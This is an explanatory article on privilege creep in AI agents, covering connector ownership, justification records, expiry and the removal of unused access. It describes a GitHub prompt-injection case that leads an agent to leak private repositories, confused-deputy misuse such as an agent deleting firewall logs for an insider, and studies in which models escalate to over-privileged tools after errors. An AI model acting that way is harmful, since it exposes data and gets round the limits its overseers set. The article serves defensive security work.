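# Preventing privilege creep in AI agents: connector owners, justifications, expiry and removal of unused access

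## What is privilege creep, and why do AI agents accumulate access?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A person sets a task in ordinary language, and the model calls a tool, reads the result and calls another until it judges the task done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent needs access to the mail system and the file store before it can begin.

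A connector is the link between an agent and an outside system, including the credentials for that link and the tools it exposes. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes a list of tools and the agent's software calls them. An agent holds rights, or permissions, through its connectors. Each right allows one kind of operation on a specified resource, such as reading support tickets or issuing refunds.

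Privilege creep is the build-up of access rights that remain usable after the need for them has ended. The problem is older than AI agents. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper from a vendor of data-access software, describes it among the users and applications of cloud systems generally, and attributes it to people finding it easier to grant a new permission than to revoke an old one. This is surely right, but it doesn't explain why granting is easier, or why agents should be more exposed than employees.

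### Tokens, scopes and borrowed identities

A connector commonly proves its authority with an access token. The term comes from OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard that lets an application reach someone's data without holding that person's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the token as a credential that represents a set of access attributes such as scope and lifetime. An authorisation server issues the token with the approval of whoever controls the resource. A scope is a named set of rights. For example, a token with the scope "files:read" lets its holder read files, and one with "files:write" lets its holder change them. Each service decides how narrow its scopes are. If the only scope for a shared drive covers the whole drive, an agent that needs one folder gets access to every folder.

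A grant is separate from the tokens issued under it. It is the act and record of giving an agent a right, including what the right is, who gave it, why and until when. Access tokens often expire quickly, but a client may also hold a refresh token, which it uses to obtain new ones, so one grant can outlast many access tokens. Some connectors do not use OAuth scopes. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and software that talks to a server over the local machine's standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment instead. Such a credential might be an API key (a long-lived secret string) with whatever rights somebody once attached to it.

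An agent's access also depends on whose identity it uses. It may act for a user, with some or all of that person's rights, or under its own dedicated account. Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that this is the first thing he wants to know about any agent. An agent that borrows credentials has different access for each user, and it may use APIs that the user had access to but never meant to involve. Scott would trust agents less than the people they work for, even when those people have every right to the data.

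An AI agent can accumulate excess access whether it uses an employee's identity or its own. An agent that uses an employee's identity inherits any unneeded access that employee has accumulated over the years. Giving the agent its own identity avoids that inheritance, but its permissions remain in place even when nobody is using it, and somebody has to maintain this second set of permissions.

### Least privilege and the agent's "job"

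Security engineers measure surplus access against the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed it among eight design principles, writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. These benefits don't depend on there being an attacker, so the principle suits AI agents, whose models can misuse a right by mistake.

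In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the default should be no access, because people notice at once when a mechanism wrongly refuses a request but may not notice in normal use when it wrongly allows one. They were writing about design errors, but the same asymmetry applies to grants and partly explains privilege creep. When an agent lacks a right it needs, its work stops and somebody complains, whereas an extra right interrupts nothing, so the pressure on administrators is almost entirely to add access.

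The principle is also difficult to apply to agents because "the job" keeps changing. The developer of a phone app builds it for fixed purposes and selects permissions to match, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fixed program, only a task description that may be different an hour later. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, and the agent no longer needs to write anything in GitLab.

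So the minimum privileges an agent needs can change within a single conversation. An organisation that does not want to decide on access for every task will tend to grant enough for all the tasks it can foresee, and leave those rights in place between tasks. This reasonably saves effort, but it means the agent's access on a given day reflects everything people have asked it to do or thought they might ask.

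### How rights build up

Agents most commonly accumulate access through small additions. A team gives the agent a new task, the connector rejects an operation, and someone adds the missing right. Each addition is easy to justify on its own, and the software is designed to make the process smooth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes what should happen when an agent's client (the software that makes requests for it) attempts an operation that its token doesn't permit. The server rejects the request and lists the scopes that the operation requires. The client then requests a new token covering those scopes and all the ones it requested before. For example, a client that started with "files:read" and now needs "files:write" requests both.

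When a request is refused for lack of a scope, the client asks for the new scope together with its old ones, because a token with only the new scope would break the operations that relied on the old ones. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should also request only what they need, and the authorisation server still has to issue the larger token. A client acting on its own behalf may abandon the request instead. But none of the procedure's four steps, from reading the error to retrying the request, drops a scope, and the procedure defines no trigger for removing one.

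Agents also accumulate access through temporary grants that nobody withdraws. Someone gives an agent access for a backlog, a data migration or an incident, intending to withdraw it afterward. But when the work ends, no error message appears, and the person who granted the access has moved on to other work. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a co-founder of JumpCloud, which sells identity-management software, describes access that outlives the assumptions behind it. Scott argues against deliberately keeping broad access just because an agent might need it again someday.

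An agent can gain years of accumulated access at once by inheriting a person's permissions. For example, an agent that an employee builds inside a business application can take on the employee's permissions and remain active after the employee changes position. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists unintended role inheritance, misconfiguration and overly broad entitlements among the causes of excessive access. Its examples are a calendar bot that can see all meeting data rather than only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Strictly speaking, access that nobody ever needed is excessive from the start and is not privilege creep. The two are hard to separate in practice because a broad grant usually had some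 purpose at the time, even if only to get a trial running.

*Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) describes a support agent whose token came from an existing integration role during a two-week trial. The agent does only one kind of lookup, but the token covers the entire customer table, and nobody narrowed it when the trial became the production service. In a scenario from the six agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to depend on its output, so anyone who proposed cutting its access would first have to find out what else might stop working.

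These accounts illustrate the mechanism clearly but do not show how common it is. Borah and the JumpCloud executive both work for companies that sell products in this area.

A connector can change after someone has approved it. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server may add, alter or disable tools while clients are connected, and it notifies them when it does. In an example from the documentation of MCP's software kit, a reporting tool receives a new description, "Run the weekly report and email it". Platforms handle such changes differently. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent automatically acquires each tool the server publishes and any later changes, which *Introducing Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Copilot Studio* presents as a convenience. According to Microsoft's *Add tools and resources from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*, all of a server's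 tools are on by default, but if someone switches off the "Allow all" setting, tools that the server adds later stay off until a person enables them. Boomi's platform, according to its *Managing MCP tools*, marks a changed tool as stale and does not update it automatically, because the change may call for new guardrails.

A new tool may let an agent use a permission that its token already carried, even though the tool itself adds nothing to the token. Suppose a mail connector holds a scope for reading and sending but offers only a search tool. A reviewer who looks at the tool list will not see the permission to send. If the server later publishes a "send" tool, the agent can send mail although nobody has made a new grant. Anyone approving a connector is therefore approving both its tools and its underlying credential, which can allow much more than the current tools do.

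### Why no event prompts removal

Employees also accumulate surplus rights. Scott describes how this usually happens when someone changes role or joins a temporary project and keeps the permissions long after the need has gone. But organisations at least have a routine for handling this, which identity specialists call joiner, mover and leaver. A new hire, transfer or resignation creates a record in the personnel system, which prompts staff or software to create, change or close accounts. The routine often works badly for transfers but tolerably for departures, because the person has visibly gone.

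An agent produces no such records, because it has no contract that ends and no new job to move into. Its purpose can disappear without any event that the access system would register. As Borah puts it, "Nobody offboards an agent". The events that should count for an agent include the end of a pilot, a team handing a task to different software, a change in a business process, and the departure of the employee who built the agent. Somebody knows about each of these events, but the people who manage access don't find out unless the organisation has arranged for them to be told. In ITPro, the JumpCloud executive proposes giving agents lifecycle events of their own.

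An agent's access is harder to manage after the person who built it leaves. If the agent used that person's credentials, closing the account may stop a service the business relies on, and the quickest fix is to give the agent a new account with equally broad rights. If the agent had its own identity, it keeps running with the same rights, but the one person who could have explained them is gone.

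Scott, in Help Net Security, thinks this is a new problem, because one agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create another agent to handle part of a task, and so lead to access decisions that nobody anticipated at deployment. The JumpCloud executive instead describes long-standing identity weaknesses whose effects autonomy makes larger. The second view seems more accurate about how rights accumulate, since any administrator of employee accounts would recognize forgotten projects and copied roles. Agents differ more in what happens to the excess access, because a model searching for a way to finish its task may well come across a folder from an old project that an employee might never think of again.

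Withdrawing a right in the records also does not always end it. The six agencies warn of systems that check entitlements only at start-up and then rely on the stored result. Saltzer and Schroeder had already advised designers to be sceptical of remembered authority checks and to update them whenever authority changes. An agent that runs for weeks on a cached approval can keep using a right after it has been withdrawn.

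### Creep and escalation

Privilege escalation means gaining rights without authorisation, for instance by exploiting a software flaw. With privilege creep, someone with the authority approved each right, and the only fault is that the approval remains in force after the reason for it has ended. Terminology varies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use "privilege compromise" for any case in which an agent gains more access than its function needs, whether through error or attack, and "scope creep" for permissions that are too broad.

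An agent's use of surplus rights is harder to detect than escalation. Escalation breaks a rule, so a monitoring system can at least check for violations. When an agent uses a surplus right, the audit log shows a trusted account performing an operation it is allowed to perform.

Privilege creep can still make an attacker's work much easier. Bistolfi and colleagues argue that an intruder who takes over an account with broad standing permissions has little need for further exploits. With agents, the intruder may not even need the account. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who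 has less. The insider gets a result they had no right to, without any change in the agent's permissions.

### A support agent over 300 days

In a hypothetical example of privilege creep, a company deploys a support agent with its own identity to read and answer customer tickets. On day 40, the company lets the agent read customer records because its answers are better when it can see what a customer bought. On day 90, a billing error causes a wave of complaints, so the company gives the agent the right to issue refunds, which the agent last uses on day 104. On day 150, the agent needs some product manuals from the shared drive. The company grants access to the whole drive because no narrower scope is available, and the agent finishes with the manuals on day 155. The agent also uses a finance report every 90 days, on days 200, 290 and 380.

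| Right | Granted | Use | Needed on day 300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Day 1 | Daily | Yes |
| Answer tickets | Day 1 | Daily | Yes |
| Read customer records | Day 40 | Daily | Yes |
| Issue refunds | Day 90 | Last used day 104 | No |
| Access the whole shared drive | Day 150 | Last used day 155 | No |
| Read the finance report | Day 200 | Every 90 days | Yes |

On day 300, the agent has six access rights but needs only four. It needed the refund right for 14 days and has kept it for another 196. It needed the shared drive for 5 days and has kept that access for another 145. In total, the two rights were used for 19 days and left open for 341 days after they were needed. This involved no privilege escalation, because someone with the authority to grant access approved every right in the table.

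Counting two surplus rights out of six probably understates the exposure, because one of them moves money, the other reaches the most documents, and rights that are harmless alone can do damage in combination. Usage records alone would not identify the surplus rights, since a right the agent still needs can go unused for just as long. The shared drive has been idle for 89 days on day 244, and so has the finance report on day 289, but the agent will need the finance report the next morning.

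## How much unneeded access do agents hold, and has it caused harm?

On day 300, the hypothetical support agent had used four of its six rights (67%) in the previous 90 days. Published figures for real systems look far worse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), which proposes lending agents authority in small, temporary amounts, cites two as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. Cloud identities use only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of about 447,000 GitHub workflows have more access than they should. Neither figure comes from AI agents or measures privilege creep itself.

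### Cloud accounts and automated workflows

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments covering the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The identities include employees' accounts and workload identities, which are virtual machines, applications, services, containers and scripts. Workload identities outnumbered people ten to one and used less than 5% of their permissions. More than 80% of them were inactive, meaning they had used none of their permissions for 90 days. Microsoft was selling a product at the time that finds and removes unused permissions, and the organisations assessed may not be typical.

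The 1% probably reflects broad roles more than gradual build-up. Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions across the three platforms, and more than half of the identities were "super admins" with all permissions on all resources. An account that holds 40,000 permissions and uses 400 of them scores 1%, and few administrators need to perform that many different operations. Their score can also fall without a new grant, because cloud providers add permissions as they launch services, and super admins receive those too.

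The percentage also depends on what counts as one permission. The table in the example counts the support agent's access to a whole shared drive as one. If the drive holds 4,000 files and an auditor counts access to each file separately, the agent holds 4,005 permissions, of which it used four in the last 90 days. Its score drops from 67% to 0.1%, although its access is the same.

Microsoft's reports measure different things, so their figures don't form a series. Its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that 2% of the 51,000 permissions granted to 209 million identities were used. Since that many identities must hold far more than 51,000 grants, the 51,000 appears to be the number of distinct permissions, and the 2% appears to be the share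 of those that anyone used. The change from 1% to 2% is therefore not evidence that organisations removed unused access.

The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which covers 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to build and test a program when its code changes. It follows steps that a developer wrote in advance, and no language model chooses among them. The researchers found that 99.8% of the workflows could write to their repository, which they considered excessive because building and testing software mostly requires only reading the code.

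But GitHub gave workflows write access by default at the time, even those that run when someone posts a comment. The 99.8% is therefore close to the share of workflows whose developers left the default alone, and only about 900 had anything narrower. Some of the workflows that kept the default presumably needed write access. GitLab, a competing service, gave the equivalent scripts no write access to its own repositories unless a developer set it up. This suggests that an organisation should look first at what a new connector receives when nobody makes a choice. The evidence doesn't show how often workflows keep access they once needed but no longer do.

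The excess still mattered for security. Koishybayev and colleagues found that 23.7% of the workflows could start in response to a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and used code from the repository. An attacker could exploit these workflows to run their own code in them.

### A survey of 205 security leaders

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) concerns AI systems. Teleport, which sells access control for computing infrastructure, commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 people by telephone in December 2025. They were chief information security officers, vice-presidents of security, security architects and platform engineers at organisations in seven industries, with 500 to more than 10,000 employees. They worked in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

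The interviewers asked how the privileges of AI systems compare with those a person would receive for the same task. In response, 51% said "slightly more" and 19% said "significantly more", which together give the often-repeated 70%. Each answer is one respondent's judgement, and nobody counted permissions. Teleport also defined AI in infrastructure broadly, including machine-to-machine communication, chat interfaces, compliance automation and incident detection as well as agentic systems, so some of the answers may have little to do with agents.

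In Teleport's survey, 35% of respondents reported a confirmed AI-related incident, and 24% suspected one but could not prove it. The incident rate was 76% in organisations where AI systems were "over-privileged" and 17% in those where they had least-privilege access.

The published question does not quite match these labels. It asks whether an AI system has more access than a person would get, and the labels are about whether it has more than it needs. A support agent that handles tickets for an entire department may well need more access than any one employee there. Teleport reports no separate question about need, and the numbers suggest that the two groups are simply the 70% and everyone else:

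0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

That is very close to the 59% of respondents with a confirmed or suspected incident. If this reading is correct, both rates include unproven suspicions, and the 17% is ten or eleven of about 62 organisations. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the sample is treated as random, the 95% intervals are about 10% to 28% for the smaller group and about 68% to 82% for the larger one.

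### Why the survey does not show cause

Interviews like Teleport's (2026) cannot establish that over-privileged AI systems "drive" higher incident rates, although the company claimed this in the headline of its press release.

The respondents described their access controls and their incidents in the same conversation. Organisations often learn what access a system had by investigating an incident. An organisation that has had no incident may have granted equally broad access without knowing it. Incidents could therefore lead organisations to report broad access, even if that access did not cause the incidents.

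The comparison of privilege levels calls for caution, because organisations that use AI for more things also tend to give it more access and have more occasions for something to go wrong. Teleport applies similar reasoning to industries. Financial services had the highest incident rate, at 84%, which Teleport attributes to further progress in adoption, not to weaker security. Teleport is also careful about its finding that organisations confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others. That difference doesn't show that a company could prevent incidents by being less confident.

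Neither industry nor confidence could explain the whole gap by itself. The lowest incident rate in any industry was 36%, so no mix of industries would average 17%, and the same reasoning applies to confidence. But Teleport publishes each comparison separately, with no analysis that holds the other factors constant, and it doesn't break down incident rates by how much an organisation uses AI.

The report also doesn't define "incident". Respondents' most common fear was that AI would confidently apply a wrong configuration, which an AI system can do with rights it needs every day. Removing its unused rights wouldn't prevent that. The survey is consistent with excess access causing harm, and the true effect is unlikely to be zero, but the ratio of 4.5 doesn't show how many incidents an organisation would avoid by trimming access. A better test would track incidents before and after organisations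 narrow their agents' rights, and compare the change with that in similar organisations that leave rights as they are.

### Do unused rights lie dormant?

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa observe that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. Unused access may be riskier when an agent holds it than when an employee does, because employees forget what they can reach, while an agent normally receives a list of its available tools whenever it works.

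Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which tools models choose when some have more privileges than the task requires. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. Each gives the model a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. For a question about a calendar, one tool might read only the calendar while another searches the whole workspace, including emails and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so a model cannot be choosing a higher-privilege tool because the others are inadequate.

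The model has five turns. Lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The model can retry the tool, try another at the same privilege level, move to a higher-privilege tool or stop. The researchers counted a scenario as over-privileged if the model used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Models most often chose tools that ran with administrator authority or skipped a safety check, and least often chose tools that affected more users or systems than the task required. Errors caused much of this. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

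Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. Two models trained to refuse harmful requests became much better at refusing, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This may be because the requests in these scenarios are legitimate, so there is nothing to refuse.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios in October 2026 on eight models, seven of which were also in the original study. They made every weaker tool fail on its first call and succeed on its second. They recorded how often a model chose a stronger tool first, and how often it used one at any point.

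| Model | Original rate | Rerun, same measure | Rerun, stronger tool first | Rerun, stronger tool at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 2.6% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 3.3% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
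| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 8.1% | 70.4% |

The five larger models ranked in the same order in both studies, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell by more than three quarters. The studies differed in tool order and in how they ran the models, so a single percentage is weak evidence. After an error, Llama also often called a tool that did not exist, which ended the run before the model could escalate.

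The third and fourth columns of percentages matter more for dormant rights. Most models rarely chose a stronger tool at the start. When Parkinson and colleagues switched the errors off for Qwen3-8B, it used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, against 56.6% by the original measure with the errors on, but they did not run this comparison on the larger models. The last column is much higher because many models tried each weaker tool once and then switched to a stronger one. The original measure excludes these cases because no untried weaker tool remained, although a second attempt at any of them would have worked.

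Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the stronger tools but completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it typically tried the three weaker tools once, reported that they had failed and stopped. An administrator who sees an agent give up like this will be inclined to grant it more access, when it only needed to retry.

Parkinson and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by labelling each tool with its privilege level and adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful option and retry at the same level. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With neither aid, it tried one weaker tool, received an error and immediately switched to a stronger one. With labels alone, it tried all three weaker tools before switching, and with both aids it retried the first tool, which worked. Across all scenarios, the two aids together raised the share of tasks this model completed without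 a stronger tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, but it still used a stronger tool in 39.3% of tasks. Yang and colleagues instead trained models to prefer lower privileges, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate of using stronger tools from 64.9% to 27.0%. Neither approach prevents the use of stronger tools nearly as reliably as not giving the agent access to them.

These percentages don't measure how often deployed agents misuse access. Both studies used simulated tools, and every scenario included three unnecessarily powerful tools and a reason to be frustrated with the others. The scenarios also have no history, so they contain no rights that were once needed but no longer are. If an agent's credential grants a right that none of its tools can use, that right may go unused, at least until the connector publishes a new tool.

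Still, the results suggest that months without use don't make an access right safe. The right may be idle only because the agent's usual tools have been working. Suppose the support agent last issued a refund on day 104. On day 300, it is handling a complaint about a bill when the customer-records tool times out. The refund tool is still in its list, and using it would close the ticket. A model that escalates after errors might use it, even after 196 days without issuing a refund.

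The same behaviour makes usage records a less reliable guide to what an agent needs. If a ticket lookup had failed on day 250 and the agent had searched the shared drive instead, its records on day 300 would show that it had used five of its six rights (83%) in the last 90 days, even though it still needed only four.

### Three incidents

Connector access can make an incident worse when it is stale, when it was too broad from the start, or when an attacker steals access that the connector does need. Only stale access is privilege creep. An agent breaking out of a test environment is escalation instead.

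In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens for Drift, Salesloft's sales-chat product, which customers connect to Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. The tokens from this one integration gave access to more than 700 customer environments, according to *AI Agent Permission Creep*, a tianpan.co blog post that draws on other people's reports. Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication did not stop the attackers, because those controls apply when a person logs in, and the integration already had delegated access.

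The attackers mainly stole access that was in use. Customers had connected the product so that it could work with their data, which required tokens. Some may have given it wider scopes than necessary or left it connected after they stopped using it, in which case excess access contributed to their losses. tianpan.co gives no breakdown of these cases. Removing unused rights would have made little difference to customers who used the integration every day. So many organisations were affected because one supplier held working tokens for hundreds of them.

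The second case is an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, which the security company Invariant Labs reported in May 2025 and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa discuss. An attacker places a malicious instruction in a public repository. The agent reads the instruction while working, follows it by opening the user's private repositories, and publishes what it finds there. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa name no victim, so the case shows that the attack can work but not that anyone suffered a loss.

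Here the access was too broad from the start. In their version of the example, the user asks the agent to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. The user has connected the agent with an older type of GitHub token, which gives it about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, including 16 that can make changes. A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack, but it would also have blocked the user's next task, fixing a failed build, which requires the agent to write code. And if the user regularly works in the private repositories, the agent's right to read them would never appear as unused. The danger came from combining that right with exposure to strangers' text and a way to publish.

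In the third case, from tianpan.co, a marketing analytics agent at a technology company had broad read access to customer data. A new employee with restricted permissions asked it for an analysis of departing customers, and it returned sensitive data that the employee could not have opened directly. The agent's access was appropriate for its normal work and had not been stolen. The agent acted as a confused deputy, like the patching agent that cleaned up firewall logs for an insider. The account doesn't name the company, and there is no published investigation to check, so it can illustrate the problem but adds little evidence.

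tianpan.co nevertheless calls permission creep "the leading cause of authorization failures in production agentic systems". The post offers no count of failures by cause, and neither of the two incidents it describes is clearly a case of creep. Such a count would be hard to produce. An investigator can usually find out which rights an attacker or an agent used, but to call one of them stale they must also know when the organisation last needed it, and an organisation that never recorded why it granted the right will struggle to say.

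## Who should answer for a connector, and what must the justification say?

Anyone deciding on day 300 whether the support agent should still be able to issue refunds needs to know why it was given that permission on day 90. The head of customer support can tell whether the billing complaints are over. The engineer who maintains the agent knows which credential grants the permission and how to remove it, but probably not whether the business still wants it. The finance director controls the payment system and may object to software issuing refunds at all, however much time it saves the support department.

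The accountable owner answers for the business need and decides whether the access continues. The technical administrator maintains the agent's configuration and credentials. The data owner controls the system that the connector reaches and sets the terms for using that system. In a small company one person may do two of these jobs, but the accountable owner should not also approve access on the data owner's behalf. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, observe that people who decide on access lean towards business or security interests depending on their position. A department head with a backlog to clear will probably lean towards business. If the access allows an agent to move money, having a second person with different interests review the decision is worth the delay.

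### Sponsors and owners in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, which organisations use to manage accounts for employees and software, now provides identities for agents too. Microsoft calls the accountable owner the "sponsor" and uses "owner" for the technical administrator. It requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity and every blueprint (the template from which an organisation creates agent identities), but owners are optional.

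| | Sponsor | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Business need, keeping or retiring the agent | Configuration and credentials |
| Mandatory? | Yes | No |
| Who can hold the role | People and some types of group | People and software accounts |
| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Can re-enable it | No | Yes |
| Can change credentials | No | Yes |
| Can change the sponsors | Yes | Yes |

A sponsor can stop an agent that is behaving strangely without waiting for an engineer, but only an owner or an administrator can restart it. Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could enable agents too, but a September 2026 correction, logged in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), removed this. If the agent has no owner, only an administrator can restart it, which may make a cautious sponsor slower to stop it. An owner can also replace the sponsors, which weakens the separation between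 the two roles. An organisation that relies on this separation should watch its logs for changes of sponsor.

Neither role covers the data owner. In Entra, an agent can receive rights through an access package, a bundle of rights that an administrator defines in advance. The agent, its sponsor or an administrator can request the package, and Entra sends the request to the approvers the package specifies. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* leaves the choice of approvers to each organisation. So the finance director can approve or refuse the refund right only if somebody has made her an approver for the package that contains it.

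Many organisations will never consciously choose a sponsor. When a person creates an agent identity through an application and names nobody, Microsoft makes that person the sponsor. It exempts people with Agent ID administrator roles, who would otherwise have to answer for agents they know nothing about. Software that creates an identity without a user present must name a sponsor. In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent generally becomes its sponsor. Simform, a software consultancy, found no setting in Microsoft's documentation for changing that default across an organisation.

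This default works well during a trial, when the builder knows best what the agent does. It works less well once a department depends on the agent, because the builder may have no authority to decide whether the department keeps it. Microsoft expects the sponsors of published agents to come from the teams that use them, but somebody still has to change the sponsor.

A group can also be a sponsor, so sponsorship continues when one person leaves. But every member has the sponsor's powers, and each may assume that another will answer questions about the agent. If the group's membership updates automatically from personnel data, a new member may also wait up to 24 hours before Entra recognises their authority, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Naming one person as sponsor and another as backup is usually better, and the group can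 serve as a further backup.

### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft gives inconsistent accounts of what happens when a sponsor leaves the organisation. Its overview of agent governance says sponsorship transfers automatically to the sponsor's manager. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* agrees, but warns that without further configuration, the agent keeps its permissions and nobody tells the manager about the transfer.

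But Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes the transfer as a task in a workflow, a sequence of actions that Entra runs when an employee joins, moves or leaves. For each agent the employee sponsors, the task adds the employee's manager as a sponsor and removes the employee. It requires the employee's manager field to be filled in. An administrator has to create the workflow and can choose which sponsor tasks to include. Simform concludes that the transfer happens only through this workflow, and that Microsoft documents no fallback for an employee whose manager field is blank. If that is right, an agent can keep running with a former employee as its sponsor.

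An organisation can settle this for its own system by creating a test employee who sponsors a harmless agent, marking the employee as having left, and checking who the sponsor is the next day. It should repeat the test with the manager field empty. Microsoft also offers ready-made workflows for sponsors who leave or change roles, but only to customers with an Agent 365 licence. These workflows transfer the sponsorship and email the manager and any co-sponsors.

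Even after a successful transfer, a manager with the authority to disable the agent may have no idea what it does. In Microsoft's sample email, the manager learns that the employee has moved and "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships". The email doesn't name the agents, their rights or their purposes, though an administrator can rewrite it. When an employee changes roles, there is also a risk that the agents go to someone who has never worked with them. The transfer task looks up the employee's manager, and if the personnel department has already updated that field, it may pick the head of the new department.

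A transfer is still a good occasion to remove access, because it is one of the few events affecting an agent that the personnel system records. If the support agent's sponsor leaves on day 180, the agent has five rights and no longer needs two of them, the refund right and the shared drive. A new sponsor who reviewed the list that day and removed both would leave the refund right open for 76 unneeded days instead of 196, and the shared drive for 25 instead of 145, which reduces the total from 341 days to 101.

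That depends on the new sponsor recognising which two rights to remove. Microsoft advises a fresh review whenever responsibility for an agent changes. *Control 2.26*, a community-written control for Entra, supplements the default transfer with a reassignment task and an escalation to the AI governance lead. It seems sensible to treat the manager as a caretaker, with perhaps two weeks to accept the role, find someone better placed or switch the agent off.

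### The connector record

The new sponsor needs a record that was complete before the previous sponsor left. Kovrr's *Count the Standing Grants Before You Shorten Them* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of AI risk software, proposes five fields: the agent, the grant and its scope, the person whose authority it comes from, the date of issue, and whether the agent has used it recently. Kovrr says the person field fails most often. Once the creator of a service account has left, an organisation can't reliably work out who authorised the account's access, so it has to record the name when it makes the grant.

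Those five fields show what access an agent has, but they do not give a reviewer enough information to decide whether the agent should keep it. A usable record also needs the purpose, an approver separate from the accountable owner, an end date and a condition for removal. The table below shows such a record for the refund right, assuming the billing error charged some customers twice.

| Field | Entry for the refund right |
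|---|---|
| Agent | Support agent |
| Resource | Payment system |
| Operations | Issue refunds of up to $60 to any customer |
| Purpose | Return the second charge to customers affected by the billing error |
| Accountable owner | Head of customer support, by name |
| Approver | Finance director, by name |
| Start | Day 90 |
| End | Day 120 |
| Evidence of use | Payment log; last refund on day 104 |
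| Condition for removal | The billing team closes the incident |

The "operations" entry should describe what the credential permits, even when the team intends something narrower. Here the payment system can enforce the $60 limit but cannot restrict the agent to the affected customers, so the record would show more access than the purpose requires. The excess would be greater for the shared drive, where the agent needs only some product manuals but can access every file. The approver can then knowingly accept the extra access or ask the technical administrator to copy the manuals somewhere else.

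Most people who request access write a much vaguer purpose. A weak justification for the refund right would be:

*The support agent needs refund access to help customers with billing problems.*

A strong one would be:

*A billing error on day 88 charged about 1,800 customers twice. The agent may return the second charge, up to $60, to customers on the billing team's list, because staff cannot clear the complaints quickly enough. Staff will handle all other refunds. Remove the right when the billing team closes the incident, or on day 120 if that comes first.*

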